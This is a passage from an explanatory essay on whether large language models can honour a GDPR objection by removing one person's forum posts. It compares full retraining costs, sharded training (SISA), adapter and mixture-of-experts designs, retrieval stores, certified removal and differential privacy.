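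A run costs the same for one objector as for 1,000, so the cost per person depends on how many people object. A developer that weighs $500 million against Nora's interests alone is assuming that nobody else will object. If retraining has to be proportionate, as the CNIL says, it seems fairer to compare the cost of a run with the interests of everyone who has objected since the last one. Even then, five million people would have to object between runs to bring the cost for a frontier model down to $100 each.

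The largest developers could afford to retrain a model occasionally. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, so a $500 million retraining would equal about five days of that spending. Retraining every month would cost $6 billion a year, or roughly 15% of annual spending at that rate.

### Meeting the deadline

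The developer normally has one month to tell Nora what it has done, or three if it can justify an extension. A 56-day run would take longer than one month but finish about 36 days before the three-month limit. If the Olmo team used those 36 days to collect objections, it would have to start a new run every 36 days. Ten runs a year would cost about $28 million. Because each run occupies the cluster for 56 days, the team would also need a second cluster. This schedule leaves no time to find the records.

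If base training sped up in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster four times as large would finish the whole process in about 21 days. That estimate is optimistic because large clusters lose time to coordination, but a well-equipped company could probably retrain a model of this size within a month. Apertus would take longer, since its main run alone would take up nearly all of the three months on the cluster assumed above.

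### Waiting for the next model

Most developers would prefer to delete Nora's data now, leave the present model alone and train the next one without it. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes pretraining as happening once per model generation. If that means once a year and objections arrive evenly, the average objector waits six months for the next run to start and another two or three months for it to finish. Someone who objects just after the developer has finalised the dataset for a run waits well over a year.

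A new version number doesn't necessarily mean that the model is free of Nora's data. Olmo 3.1 Think came from further training of Olmo 3's weights, so it started with whatever Olmo 3 had learned from its training data. The developer therefore has to promise Nora a model pretrained from scratch without her data.

There is a good case for waiting. Retraining early would cost millions of dollars and change little that anyone could observe, because the current model probably can't recite most of her posts. Waiting may also protect her privacy. Shrishak notes that someone who can query a model before and after a deletion might work out what the developer removed. This is presumably harder when the new model also differs from the old one in many other ways.

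But the old model stays in use. Nora objected to what the developer is doing now, and a stranger could still get her email address out of the old model before a better one is released next year. The developer may also keep the old model available after that for customers who have built products on it.

Whether to retrain now or wait should depend mainly on what the present model can reveal. If thorough tests draw out nothing about Nora, waiting does her little harm. If the model does produce her address or her diagnosis, waiting is defensible only if the developer blocks those answers in the meantime and commits to a date for retiring the model. Shrishak describes a similar policy, in which the developer deletes the stored data on request, then retires and retrains the model once enough requests have accumulated. He combines this with differential privacy, a training method that limits how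 much any one record can affect the model during the wait. He does not say how many requests are enough, and a developer who can choose the number has an obvious reason to set it high.

A retirement date matters much less for a model with public weights. The next model is trained without Nora's data, but anyone who kept a copy of the old one can still use it.

### What perfect retraining leaves

Even if the developer finds every record in the forget set, retrains the model and replaces every copy of the old one, a stranger might still learn something about Nora from the new model. Researchers often call retraining the gold standard of unlearning, but Bogen and colleagues put that phrase in quotation marks because removing records does not guarantee anything about a model's answers.

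One example is a deleted phone number, which a model could produce again because it has learned what phone numbers look like. This risk is mostly theoretical, since a random guess at seven digits has a one in ten million chance of being right. Email addresses are easier to guess, particularly those that combine a first name, a surname and a common provider.

A model retrained without her records can also learn the same information from other people's, as it would learn her diagnosis from the friend's thread. Bogen and colleagues describe CommonCanvas, an image model trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. It can still draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse because the training set included personal photographs in which he appears.

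A third possibility is that the model infers Nora's condition. Someone could tell it that she stopped driving for a year, avoids night shifts and takes a particular drug, and ask what condition she might have. A model that has learned about epilepsy from other patients and textbooks could give the right answer without any record of her. The developer could only make the model unable to do this by removing a good deal of its medical knowledge, which would make it worse for everyone, including people with epilepsy.

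Whether this matters depends on why Nora objected. Bogen and colleagues argue that if the complaint is that a developer used someone's data without consent, removing the records may be enough, even if the model can still draw conclusions about that person. If Nora is afraid of exposure, she also needs suppression. The two remedies can conflict because a filter that blocks her email address may need to store it.

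Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, distinguish requests to forget particular texts from requests to forget everything about a person, and consider the second kind much harder because knowledge about one person is intertwined with knowledge about others. A 2026 conference paper, *Position: The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs*, would reserve the word "unlearning" for removing a precisely specified set of data. That seems sensible, because a developer can specify forty posts to leave out of training but can't clearly define what counts as information about Nora. Removing all of it would at least mean deleting things that other people wrote, such as her friend's thread or a local newspaper's report of a charity run, and those people may want their words to stay.

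Retraining also doesn't affect what a chatbot looks up while answering. If Nora's posts are still on the forum and the chatbot can search the web, it can read her diagnosis there and repeat it.

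## Can training be split so that only a part has to be redone?

The best-known form of sharded training is SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training), which Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Machine Unlearning*.

### Shards, slices and votes

SISA has four steps:

1. The developer divides the training data into S shards, with each record in exactly one of them.
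2. It trains a separate model on each shard and passes nothing between these models.
3. Within a shard, it adds the data in R slices. It trains on slice 1, saves a copy of the weights (a checkpoint), trains on slices 1 and 2 together, saves again, and so on.
4. To answer a question, it runs all S models and combines their outputs, by majority vote or by averaging their probabilities.

Suppose one of Nora's posts is in slice 30 of shard 7. The developer deletes it, loads shard 7's checkpoint from after slice 29, and retrains from there. The other models weren't trained on the post, so they don't need to change. This is exact unlearning, though the reference model is now also sharded.

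After one deletion at a random place in a shard, the developer still has to redo at least two thirds of that shard's training on average, so slicing speeds up retraining by a factor of 1.5 at best. The speed-up is limited because the later stages train on more data, so they make up most of the work, and a deletion nearly always affects some of them.

### How many shards a deletion touches

Bourtoule and colleagues report that SISA, with 20 shards and 50 slices, was 4.63 times as fast as full retraining on Purchase, a set of shopping records. It was 2.45 times as fast on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, and 1.36 times as fast on ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million labelled photographs. Most of the difference comes from how many records the team deleted (8 from Purchase, 18 from SVHN and 39 from ImageNet) rather than from the difficulty of the tasks.

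A random deletion misses any given shard with probability 1 − 1/S, so K deletions all miss it with probability (1 − 1/S)^K. The expected number of shards touched is therefore:

S · (1 − (1 − 1/S)^K)

Slices reduce the work a little further. If n random deletions fall in the same shard, the developer has to redo about 1 − 2/((n+1)(n+2)) of that shard's training. The table shows the combined effect of shards and slices for 20 shards. Its first row is for a smaller version of ImageNet that the team also tried.

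| Random deletions | Shards touched, out of 20 | Predicted speed-up | Reported speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (Mini-ImageNet) | 3.7 | 7.9 | 8.01 |
| 8 (Purchase) | 6.7 | 4.3 | 4.63 |
| 18 (SVHN) | 12.1 | 2.3 | 2.45 |
| 39 (ImageNet) | 17.3 | 1.4 | 1.36 |
| 60 | 19.1 | 1.2 | |
| 200 | 20.0 | 1.0 | |

The reported figures are therefore sound, although the close match is partly guaranteed because the team measured time by counting the examples to retrain on.

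Bourtoule and colleagues put the limit at three deletions per shard, beyond which about 95% of the shards need retraining. *How to Protect Models against Adversarial Unlearning?* (2025) confirms that SISA takes about as long as full retraining when every shard needs an update.

Handling requests one at a time does not avoid the limit. Each request takes about a twentieth of the computation of a full run, so 20 requests take as much as one full retraining that could have dealt with them all. *IDSISA* (2026) reports times for a small image classifier. Ten separate requests took 927 minutes (about 15 hours) with SISA, compared with 80 to 100 hours for ten full retrainings. But a single full retraining that left out all ten records would have taken only 8 to 10 hours.

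Bourtoule and colleagues expected requests to be rare, citing Google research that suggests a rate of about one per million records. But the benefit of sharding depends on the number of deletions, not their share of the data. At that rate, Olmo 3's 9.7 billion documents would lead to 9,700 deletions, so the developer would need more than 3,200 shards to gain much.

### Grouping the data by person

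If the developer assigns posts to shards at random, one person's objection can affect many shards. Nora's forty posts would be spread across about 17 of 20 shards, and a forum member's 200 posts would almost certainly be spread across all 20. If the developer instead assigns posts by author, Nora's objection affects only one shard, and it would take objections from about 60 people to affect 19.

Grouping by author still leaves other members' quotations of Nora in other shards. Keeping the whole forum in one shard would be better, because that shard would also contain the quotations and the friend's thread. Objections from other members would require retraining the same shard, so one retraining could cover several of them.

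Bourtoule and colleagues also tried grouping records by how likely their owners were to object. In their simulation, people in one country were ten times as likely to request deletion as people in the largest country. Grouping reduced the expected retraining but lowered accuracy from 95.7% to 94.4%. They warn that people whom a model serves badly may be more likely to object, and that grouping their data could make its predictions less fair. For example, only one of the 20 models would have learned from the epilepsy forum, and the other 19 could outvote that model on a question about seizures.

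### What sharding costs in accuracy

Each model in SISA is trained on only a fraction of the data. On Purchase and SVHN, this lowered accuracy by less than 2 percentage points. On ImageNet, the share of photographs for which the right label was among the system's five highest-ranked labels fell by 19.45 points. Averaging the models' probabilities instead of counting votes recovered about 4 points on average.

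A better remedy was to start each shard's model from one already trained on public images. With 10 shards, the loss in top-five accuracy on another image set then fell below 1 point. But SISA cannot remove the influence of a public image by retraining only one shard's model, since all the shards' models now depend on the public images.

More recent results are mixed. In *Exact Unlearning via Quantized Sufficient Statistics* (2026), going from 5 shards to 200 lowered accuracy by only 1.4 points on two tabular datasets and 2.2 on a text classification task, so training for easy tasks can be split into many shards with little loss. *IDSISA* improves accuracy by letting the shards' models learn from one another through distillation, but a deletion in one shard can then force the developer to retrain others, because the deleted data may have influenced them too. Ren and colleagues conclude that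 the basic trade-off remains, since using more shards reduces the retraining needed for each deletion but gives the developer more models to train and maintain.

### Why a large language model gains little

Splitting Olmo 3's 5.5 trillion training tokens among 20 models would leave each with 275 billion. No model could combine facts from different models' shares of the data, and the developer would have to run all 20 to generate each token of an answer.

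*DP2Unlearning* (2025) calls SISA impractical for language models because of the cost of saving checkpoints, retraining and running the models. Storage is probably the smallest of these costs. A thousand checkpoints (20 shards with 50 slices each) of a model with 32 billion weights would fill about 64 terabytes at two bytes per weight. Storing them would cost about $1,500 a month at one of the cloud prices that Bourtoule and colleagues quote. Also saving what the training software needs to resume would multiply this several times, but storage would still cost little compared with running 20 models.

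If the developer trains one network on everything, it has a single shard and can save time only by restarting from a checkpoint, which helps little when Nora's posts are scattered through the run. The developer could instead place the epilepsy forum near the end of training, so that deleting a post would require little retraining. But models forget text they saw only early on, as Wei and colleagues found with their invented biographies, so moving Nora's posts to the end would make the model more likely to memorise them.

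Designs for language models therefore usually keep one large shared model, called the base, and isolate only some of the data.

### Adapters on a fixed base

One option is to leave the base unchanged and put everything learned from later data into adapters. In the common form known as LoRA, each layer uses the weights

W = W₀ + XᵀY

where W₀ is the base's own matrix, which stays fixed, and X and Y are much smaller matrices that training can change. Setting X or Y to zero restores the original layer exactly.

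*Towards Scalable Exact Machine Unlearning Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Choromanski and colleagues, 2024) describes S3T, a method that combines adapters with shards and slices. Within a shard, the developer trains the adapter in the top layer on slice 1, freezes it, then trains the adapter in the layer below on slices 1 and 2, and so on down the layers. Data in slice 3 therefore affects only the third adapter and those below it. If someone whose data is in slice 3 objects, the developer switches those adapters off and keeps using the rest, without retraining.

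A deletion from slice 1 disables every adapter, so the developer trains several copies in advance, each with the slices in a different order. With four slices, the orders might be 1-2-3-4, 4-1-2-3, 3-4-1-2 and 2-3-4-1. After a deletion from slice 1, the last copy still has working adapters for slices 2, 3 and 4. The expected number of deletions the system can survive provably stops growing once there are as many copies as slices.

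Before any deletions, S3T scored only slightly below ordinary fine-tuning on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, with 51.6% against 51.8% for Llama 2 with 13 billion weights. The gap was larger for the 7-billion version on a test of truthfulness, with 43.0% against 46.3%. Quality then declines as deletions switch off more adapters, until the developer has to retrain them. In an experiment with an image classifier, handling 1,000 deletions took 2.8 times as long in total with SISA as with S3T, and 25 times as long with full retraining. S3T also needs less storage than SISA for each copy, because it keeps one checkpoint for all the slices, but training the extra copies takes more computation.

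Other work has made the pieces smaller. *Exact Unlearning of Finetuning Data via Model Merging at Scale* (2025) merges up to 2,500 separately fine-tuned models, enough for each client or document collection to have its own model. *Separable Expert Architecture* (2026) puts everything a system learns about a user into one file, so deleting the file removes that user's data.

All these methods erase only data used for fine-tuning or personalisation. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues assume that nobody asks to delete pretraining data, and *Separable Expert Architecture* requires a base model with no information that identifies users. Nora's posts came from a web crawl, so they are in the pretraining data. The methods would help her if a company had fine-tuned a model on the epilepsy forum and the base model had not already been trained on it.

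### Modules that the developer can drop

*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) presents a model of the same name that isolates much larger bodies of text. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer has several sub-networks called experts and a router chooses which of them process each token. Each of FlexOlmo's experts belongs to one data source, whereas ordinary training sends all the data through the same router and attention layers, so no expert belongs to a single source.

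The team first trained a public model with 7 billion weights on 1 trillion tokens of web text. For each of seven other collections, including news, code and Reddit posts, it copied the public model's expert and trained only the copy and its router entry, using 50 billion tokens. The public expert ran alongside with its weights frozen, so each new expert learned to work with it and, indirectly, with the others. The team could then combine the experts without training on all the data together.

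To remove a collection, the developer deletes its expert and the matching row of the router. When the team dropped the news expert, the model got worse at writing news but hardly changed on unrelated tasks. Removal is exact except when the developer has used an optional final step, which tunes the whole router on public texts chosen for their resemblance to the private collections. The remaining rows may then carry a faint trace of the deleted collection. For exact removal, the developer has to repeat this step or skip it. Skipping it lowers the average score on 31 tasks from 52.4 to 51.3.

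Training the parts separately lowers quality somewhat. In a smaller test with four collections, FlexOlmo averaged 47.8, while a model trained jointly on the same data scored 51.5 with about twice the computation. When the joint model had the same computation as FlexOlmo and half the data, it scored 46.3. The full version of FlexOlmo is also much larger than the public model, with 37 billion weights (20 billion active for each token) compared with 7 billion.

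Each expert is trained on far more data than one person's objection would cover. All the Reddit posts share an expert, so to remove one user's posts the developer must either drop that expert entirely or retrain it without them. Retraining is fairly cheap, though. Training the public model took three days on 512 chips, and at that speed 50 billion tokens would take about 1,800 chip-hours, or $3,700 at $2 per chip-hour. The true figure would be somewhat higher because the frozen expert has to run as well.

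Training one expert per person would be impractical and could create a new privacy problem. *MetaMoE* (2026) points out that FlexOlmo's router starts from an average of numerical summaries of each owner's texts. An average over millions of Reddit posts reveals little about anyone, but Nora's would cover only her forty posts and so would summarise what she wrote.

In any case, Nora's posts would be in the public model, not in a removable expert. The public model was trained on text from Common Crawl, which includes her forum and which the design treats as free to use. Removing her posts would mean retraining the public model and then every expert built on it. FlexOlmo is better suited to a newspaper or hospital that contributes its own archive and may later withdraw it than to someone whose words a crawler collected.

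### Keeping the data outside the weights

A developer can also keep some of the data in a searchable store that the model consults while it writes. *SILO Language Models* (2023) trains the weights only on permissively licensed text and puts everything else in the store. To predict the next word, the system finds similar passages in the store and takes into account the words that followed them. Nora never licensed her posts, so they would go into the store. The weights would never have been trained on them, so deleting them from the store would remove them completely.

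The drawback is that the model depends heavily on the store. SILO alone did well on the kinds of text its licensed data covered but poorly on others, and adding the store closed most of the gap to a Pythia model trained without such restrictions.

Limited memory language models keep facts in a searchable store and everything else in the model itself. *Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which an automatic annotator marks the facts in the training text. The training loss skips the marked words, so the model is not directly trained to reproduce them. Instead, it learns to emit a special token where a fact is needed. The token triggers a search of the store, and the system inserts the closest match into the text.

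A Co-LMLM model with 360 million weights correctly answered 21.7% of the questions in SimpleQA, a hard factual test, compared with 1.3% for an ordinary model of the same size trained on the same data. The store holds up to 2.2 billion entries, each linked to its source document, so the developer could find every entry that came from Nora's posts.

But deleting those entries would not be exact unlearning, because the weights were still trained on the rest of her posts, including any personal details the annotator failed to mark. Switching off the store shows how much factual knowledge the weights hold. Co-LMLM's score on SimpleQA fell to 0.5%, but its score on a test of completing factual statements fell only from 54.5% to 33.3%. Some of that remaining 33.3% is probably good guessing.

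In *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, Raeesi and Roed (2026) tested deletion on an earlier model of this type, described in *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2025). The model stores facts in a database as triplets such as "Geri Halliwell – Famous For – Spice Girls". Across 12,228 deletions, it gave the deleted answer 0.11% of the time with the database switched off. With the database on, it gave the answer 0.7% of the time using the original database and 13.6% using one that the researchers had filled with related entries. For instance, after they deleted the entry for the capital of the United States, the model could still find Washington, D.C. in the entry for the seat of the US government.

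Nora could have the same problem. The developer might delete an entry that links her to epilepsy but miss one that lists her as a speaker at an epilepsy charity's meeting. This is easier to fix than a trace in the weights, because a person can read the store and delete the second entry too. But the audit covered only one model, with 382 million weights, and nobody has shown that models as large as those people use every day would keep so few facts in their weights.

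### Choosing the design before training

A developer cannot apply any of these designs to Nora's posts once an ordinary model has trained on them. To convert Olmo 3 to one of them, the Allen Institute would have to train it again from the beginning. That run could leave her posts out, so the new design would benefit only people who object later.

The developer also has to make the important choices before it knows who will object. It must decide whether to group text by author or by website, how many deletions to prepare for, and which text is safe enough for a base that it never expects to change. FlexOlmo's base includes posts from a public forum because anyone can read them, while SILO's excludes such posts because nobody licensed them.

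## Can a model be changed with a proof that the data's influence is gone?

Certified removal updates a finished model's weights, with a proof of how close the result is to a model retrained without the data. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues defined the idea in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (2019) and built a version for simple classifiers. A version for large language models would let a developer answer Nora within the GDPR's deadline and show her a mathematical bound on her data's remaining influence. Existing methods work on much smaller models.

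### What the certificate promises

Certified removal relaxes exact unlearning by allowing a small gap between the probability distributions of the changed model and the reference model. As before, A is the training procedure, D all the data, F the forget set, R the retain set and U the unlearning procedure. For every set S of possible weights, the method must satisfy:

e^(−ε) ≤ P[ U(A(D), F) ∈ S ] / P[ A(R) ∈ S ] ≤ e^ε

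If ε is 0, this is exact unlearning. If ε is 1, no outcome can be more than 2.7 times as likely under removal as under retraining, or the reverse. A relaxed version adds a small allowance δ:

P[ U(A(D), F) ∈ S ] ≤ e^ε · P[ A(R) ∈ S ] + δ

The same must hold with the two probabilities swapped. δ is roughly the chance that the main bound fails, and researchers often set it at 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000.

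Suppose a stranger thinks there is a 50% chance that the developer trained on Nora's posts and then removed them, and a 50% chance that it never used them. The stranger knows exactly how the method works and can inspect every weight. Leaving δ aside, if ε is 0.1, the stranger can become at most 52% sure that the developer trained on the posts. The limit rises to 73% if ε is 1, and to over 99% if ε is 5.

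The developer chooses ε. *Governing AI Forgetting* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2026) treats ε as ranging from zero (complete removal) to infinity (ignoring the request). Lowering ε makes the model less accurate.

### The Newton step

Guo and colleagues' method starts from a model trained until its loss is as low as possible. At that point, the gradients of all the records add up to zero. If the record to be removed contributes a gradient Δ, the gradients of the remaining records add up to −Δ, so the weights no longer minimise the loss once that record is gone.

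To find the new minimum, the method uses the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the remaining records' loss. Moving the weights by a small amount v changes the gradient by about H·v. The gradient has to go from −Δ to zero, so H·v must equal Δ. This gives the Newton step:

new weights = old weights + H⁻¹ · Δ

Here H⁻¹ is the inverse of H, and both H and Δ are calculated at the old weights.

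Take a model that consists of a single constant w, fitted to the numbers 1, 2 and 6 by least squares. It minimises (w − 1)² + (w − 2)² + (w − 6)², so w is the average, 3. Now remove the 6:

- The removed record's gradient is 2 × (3 − 6) = −6.
- The Hessian of the two remaining records is 2 + 2 = 4.
- The new constant is 3 + (−6)/4 = 1.5.

Retraining on 1 and 2 also gives 1.5. The step is exact because a squared loss has the same curvature everywhere, so the gradient changes by exactly H·v. With other losses, the curvature changes between the old weights and the new ones, so the step generally misses the retrained weights. For example, if the loss is the fourth power of each distance, the fitted constant is about 3.42. One step after removing the 6 gives 2.70, while retraining still gives 1.5.

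That example is extreme because it removes a third of the data. Removing one record from a large dataset barely moves the minimum, so the error is much smaller. A second step reduces the error further. *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025) considers models with about as many weights as training records. With p weights, the error shrinks like p^(−0.5) after one step and like p^(−1.5) after two. For 10,000 weights, ignoring constant factors, the error is 0.01 after one step and 0.000001 after two.

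### Why the method needs noise

Even a tiny error in removing a record's influence can reveal that the record was used in training. Guo and colleagues describe a model in which one weight depends on a single record. Training without the record leaves that weight at exactly zero. If removal leaves it at 0.001, anyone who looks at the weight can tell that the model was trained on the record.

The remedy is to add enough random noise that nobody can tell the leftover error from chance. Guo and colleagues add it during the original training, as a random term in the loss. The amount of noise limits how much leftover error it can hide. Each removal adds to that error, and once the total reaches the limit, the developer has to retrain from scratch. Because the noise is added during training, the developer has to choose the amount, and accept the loss of accuracy, before anyone objects.

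In a test of this method on a million photographs of scenes, with ε set to 1, accuracy fell from 88.6% to 83.3%. In return, the model could handle more than 10,000 removals before it needed retraining. Each removal took about half a second, compared with two minutes for retraining.

The two-minute time is so short because the team trained only a linear classifier, using features from a much larger network that other researchers had trained on a billion Instagram images. The certificate does not cover those images, just as the adapter methods do not cover the base model's data.

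Some records are also harder to remove than others. When Guo and colleagues removed handwritten digits from a classifier, oddly shaped ones required the largest changes to the weights, and typical ones the smallest. If the same is true of text, removing an unusual personal story would use more of the budget than removing a routine product review.

### How many records a model can lose

Noise makes a model less accurate, which limits how many records a developer can remove before the model is no longer worth keeping. Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues (2021), in *Remember What You Want to Forget*, call this limit the deletion capacity. It is the largest number of records that a method can remove, whichever records people withdraw, while keeping the expected loss on new data within 0.01 of the best possible.

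Their method takes a Newton step and then adds noise. It applies to convex losses, which are bowl-shaped, so every low point is equally low. The step's error grows with the square of the share of data removed, so removing a small share needs very little noise. With n training records and d weights, the capacity is at least about n/d^(1/4). Methods that add enough noise to hide any records, without looking at which ones people want removed, reach only about n/d^(1/2). For a million records and 10,000 weights, ignoring constants, the capacities are 100,000 and 10,000 removals respectively.

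Later work refined both figures. Huang and Canonne (2023), in *Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy*, determined exactly how much the noise-only methods can achieve. *The Utility and Complexity of in- and out-of-Distribution Machine Unlearning* (2024) shows that the capacity need not shrink as the number of weights grows if the removed records resemble the rest.

Objectors may not resemble everyone else, though. Sekhari and colleagues prove that in some problems no method can remove more than a certain fraction of the data without harming accuracy, even with access to all the remaining records. If many members of the epilepsy forum objected and few other people did, the model would become less accurate about epilepsy, however well the developer removed the influence of their posts.

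The developer must also have kept the right information. Sekhari and colleagues' method needs the Hessian and the records to be removed, but not the rest of the training data. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) shows that the trained model and the records to be removed are not always enough. For example, suppose a model stores only the average of its training data. It would store 3 if the data were 1, 2 and 6, and also if they were 1, 2, 3 and 6. Removing the 6 should give 1.5 in the first case and 2 in the second, but a developer who has only the 3 and the 6 can't tell which is right. In Nora's case, a developer that wants to use a Newton step should calculate it before deleting her posts, because the calculation needs their gradient.

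### Why the step fails on large models

The Newton step assumes that the loss is bowl-shaped and that the weights are at its lowest point. A neural network's loss has many minima and saddle points, and developers stop training a language model long before the gradient reaches zero. At such a point the Hessian may have no inverse, or the step may increase the loss. Retraining could also end at a different minimum, so there is no single set of weights that the step should reach.

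The Hessian's size is an equally serious problem. It has one entry for every pair of weights, so a model with a billion weights has a Hessian with 10¹⁸ entries. At two bytes each, they would fill 2 exabytes, which would cost about $47 million a month to store at the cloud price used above for SISA's checkpoints. Inverting the matrix by ordinary methods would take around 10²⁷ operations, about twice as many as training Grok 4 took. The Hessian for Olmo 3, which has 32 billion weights, would have about 10²¹ entries.

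Some methods approximate the step without writing out the whole matrix, but the noise would still be a problem. *On Optimization Complexity of Second-Order Certified Unlearning* (2026) gives a bound in which noise of size σ on each of d weights moves the model by about σ·√d in total. At the same noise level, a model with 32 billion weights would therefore move about 180 times as far as one with a million.

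### Certificates for neural networks

Since 2024, several groups have proved removal guarantees that do not require a convex loss. Their methods train the model further on the remaining training data and add noise, instead of calculating a single update to its parameters.

*Langevin Unlearning* (Chien, Wang and colleagues, 2024) adds noise at every step of the original training too. After enough steps, the probability distribution of the weights depends on the data and not on where training started. When someone objects, the developer continues the same noisy training without that person's data, which moves the distribution towards the one that retraining would have produced. The proof covers neural networks with smooth loss functions, but the guaranteed speed of convergence depends exponentially on several settings. This makes the bound too loose to use, so the team tested the method only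 on logistic regression, a convex problem.

Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, removed the conditions on the loss and on the original training. Their noisy fine-tuning has three stages:

1. Shrink the weights if, taken together, they exceed a set length.
2. Train on the retain set, limiting the length of each gradient and adding noise at every step, until the bound reaches the chosen ε and δ.
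3. Train on the retain set without noise to recover accuracy. This cannot weaken the guarantee, because it never uses the removed data.

The certificate compares the result with a retrained model that has gone through the same three stages, so it does not guarantee the model's quality. Mu and Klabjan (2024), in *Rewind-to-Delete*, point out that a developer could satisfy this kind of definition perfectly by drawing all the weights at random, whether or not the person's data was included.

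Koloskova and colleagues first tested networks with about 4,000 and 20,000 weights, removing a random tenth of the data with ε set to 1. In the example they plot, the second stage cut accuracy almost to zero and the third restored it. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, the larger network reached 50% accuracy after 23 passes over the data, while retraining took 30.

The method did much worse on a larger network. Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning*, applied it to ViT-Tiny, an image model with several million weights. Accuracy fell from 88% to below 20% and had not recovered after 300 further training steps. The noise on each weight was modest, but over millions of weights it overwhelmed the training signal. They instead propose dividing the weights into blocks and adding noise to one block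 at a time, which keeps the same guarantee and loses much less accuracy.

Dolgova and Stich also give a general reason to doubt that such certificates can save much work. Koloskova and colleagues' proof holds whatever weights the procedure starts from, including random ones. If the procedure reliably turns a trained model into a good certified one in T steps, its guarantee implies that it can also turn random weights into a nearly as good model in T steps. That amounts to retraining from scratch, so the procedure cannot be faster than the fastest retraining. If this is right, the savings that Koloskova and colleagues measured may come more from comparison with a slow retraining baseline than from anything the original model had learned.

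A certificate can avoid this problem by using the fact that the original and retrained models are close together, but this requires knowing how close they are. Dolgova and Stich estimated the distance by training ten pairs of models, with one model in each pair trained without the removed data, so their certificate is only as reliable as that estimate. Doing the same for Olmo 3 would take twenty full training runs and cost about $55 million, though the developer could reuse the estimate for similar requests. The two models in each pair also have to share the same random choices during training, which is hard to arrange on a large cluster.

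Mu and Klabjan's method goes back to an earlier checkpoint, trains from there without the removed data and adds noise once at the end. The noise it needs is

σ = 2mG · h(K) · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / (L·n·ε)

where m of the n records are to be removed, G limits the size of any record's gradient, L limits how quickly gradients change, and K is the number of steps that the developer repeats. The factor h(K) falls to zero when the developer repeats the whole run.

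Nora's forty posts out of 9.7 billion documents make m/n tiny, which helps, but h(K) also grows exponentially with the length of the original run. Over Olmo 3's 690,000 steps, h(K) would exceed 10²⁹⁰ unless the developer repeated every step, even if the learning rate times L were only 0.001. The proof also assumes that each step uses the whole dataset, which would take too much compute for any developer of a language model.

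Mu and Klabjan's experiments are closer to Nora's situation than most, because they removed all the data of particular people. One used photographs of 100 celebrities. However, the team fixed the amount of noise in advance instead of calculating it for a chosen ε, so the result shows how much that amount of noise reduces the model's performance, but not how much a particular guarantee would.

The table gives the largest models that the four groups tested.

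| Method | Largest model tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Langevin unlearning | Linear classifier on features from a public network | Accuracy similar to retraining |
| Noisy fine-tuning | Three added layers on a frozen public network, ResNet-18 | 85% on CIFAR-10 after 9 passes over the data, compared with 10 for retraining |
| Rewind-to-delete | All of ResNet-18, about 11 million weights | Test score of 0.953 after repeating 74% of training, compared with 0.984 for retraining (0.5 is guessing) |
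| Block-wise noisy fine-tuning | ResNet-18 and ViT-Tiny | 83.4% on CIFAR-10 after removing one category, compared with 86.1% for retraining |

Olmo 3 has nearly 3,000 times as many weights as ResNet-18, and none of these experiments used a model that generates text. Ren and colleagues likewise regard non-convex losses as a barrier to applying certificates to large models in practice. Certificates do seem useful on the small models where they work. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) measured very small values of ε for certified methods, and often values in the tens or higher for methods without a bound.

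### Differential privacy as advance protection

A developer can obtain a similar guarantee before anyone objects by training with differential privacy. The definition is almost the same as for certified removal, but without a removal step. For any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record:

P[ A(D) ∈ S ] ≤ e^ε · P[ A(D′) ∈ S ] + δ

The trained model is then already hard to distinguish from one that never used the record. So, as Guo and colleagues note, the developer can satisfy the definition of certified removal for that record without changing the model.

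The usual way to train with differential privacy is to limit the length of each record's gradient, so that no record can move the weights far, and to add noise to the sum of the gradients at every step. This reduces accuracy more than certified removal does, because the noise has to mask every record, not only those that people later withdraw. Guo and colleagues compared the two on photographs of house numbers. At an ε of about 0.1, a network trained entirely with differential privacy had an accuracy of 22.7%. When they used differential privacy for the lower layers and certified removal for the last one, accuracy rose to 71.2%.

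Differential privacy has nevertheless been applied to language models, unlike any of the certificates above. In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a model with 1 billion weights, which it had trained with differential privacy from the start. The guarantee has an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Google said the model performed about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier.

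VaultGemma's guarantee applies to one record, which is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, but Nora's writing could be spread over many sequences. For a group of k records, the standard formula given by Koloskova and colleagues replaces ε with k·ε and δ with k·e^(kε)·δ. The table applies this formula to VaultGemma's figures. Its last column shows how sure a stranger who starts from even odds could become that the developer trained on Nora's text.

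| Sequences containing her text | ε | δ | Limit on the stranger's certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 88% |
| 2 | 4 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ | 98% |
| 5 | 10 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 99.995% |
| 10 | 20 | 0.53 | None of practical use |
| 40 | 80 | Above 1 | None |

If each of Nora's forty posts were in a different sequence, the guarantee would not cover them as a group. Even packed end to end, they would fill about ten sequences. The formula is pessimistic, and a more careful calculation would improve the middle rows, but probably not enough to make the last one useful.

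Without a guarantee, the model may still reveal nothing. Each sequence keeps its own protection, so a detail Nora mentioned only once, such as her neurologist's name, still has an ε of 2. Her name and email address, which she would most like to protect, lose the most protection because they appear under every post.

The developer could instead define a record as everything one person wrote. To protect forty sequences at the original ε, the standard formula requires at least forty times as much noise. The developer would also have to know who wrote what before training, which is possible for a forum with user accounts but difficult for a general web crawl. The friend's thread about Nora's diagnosis would still belong to the friend's record, so Nora's protection would not cover it.

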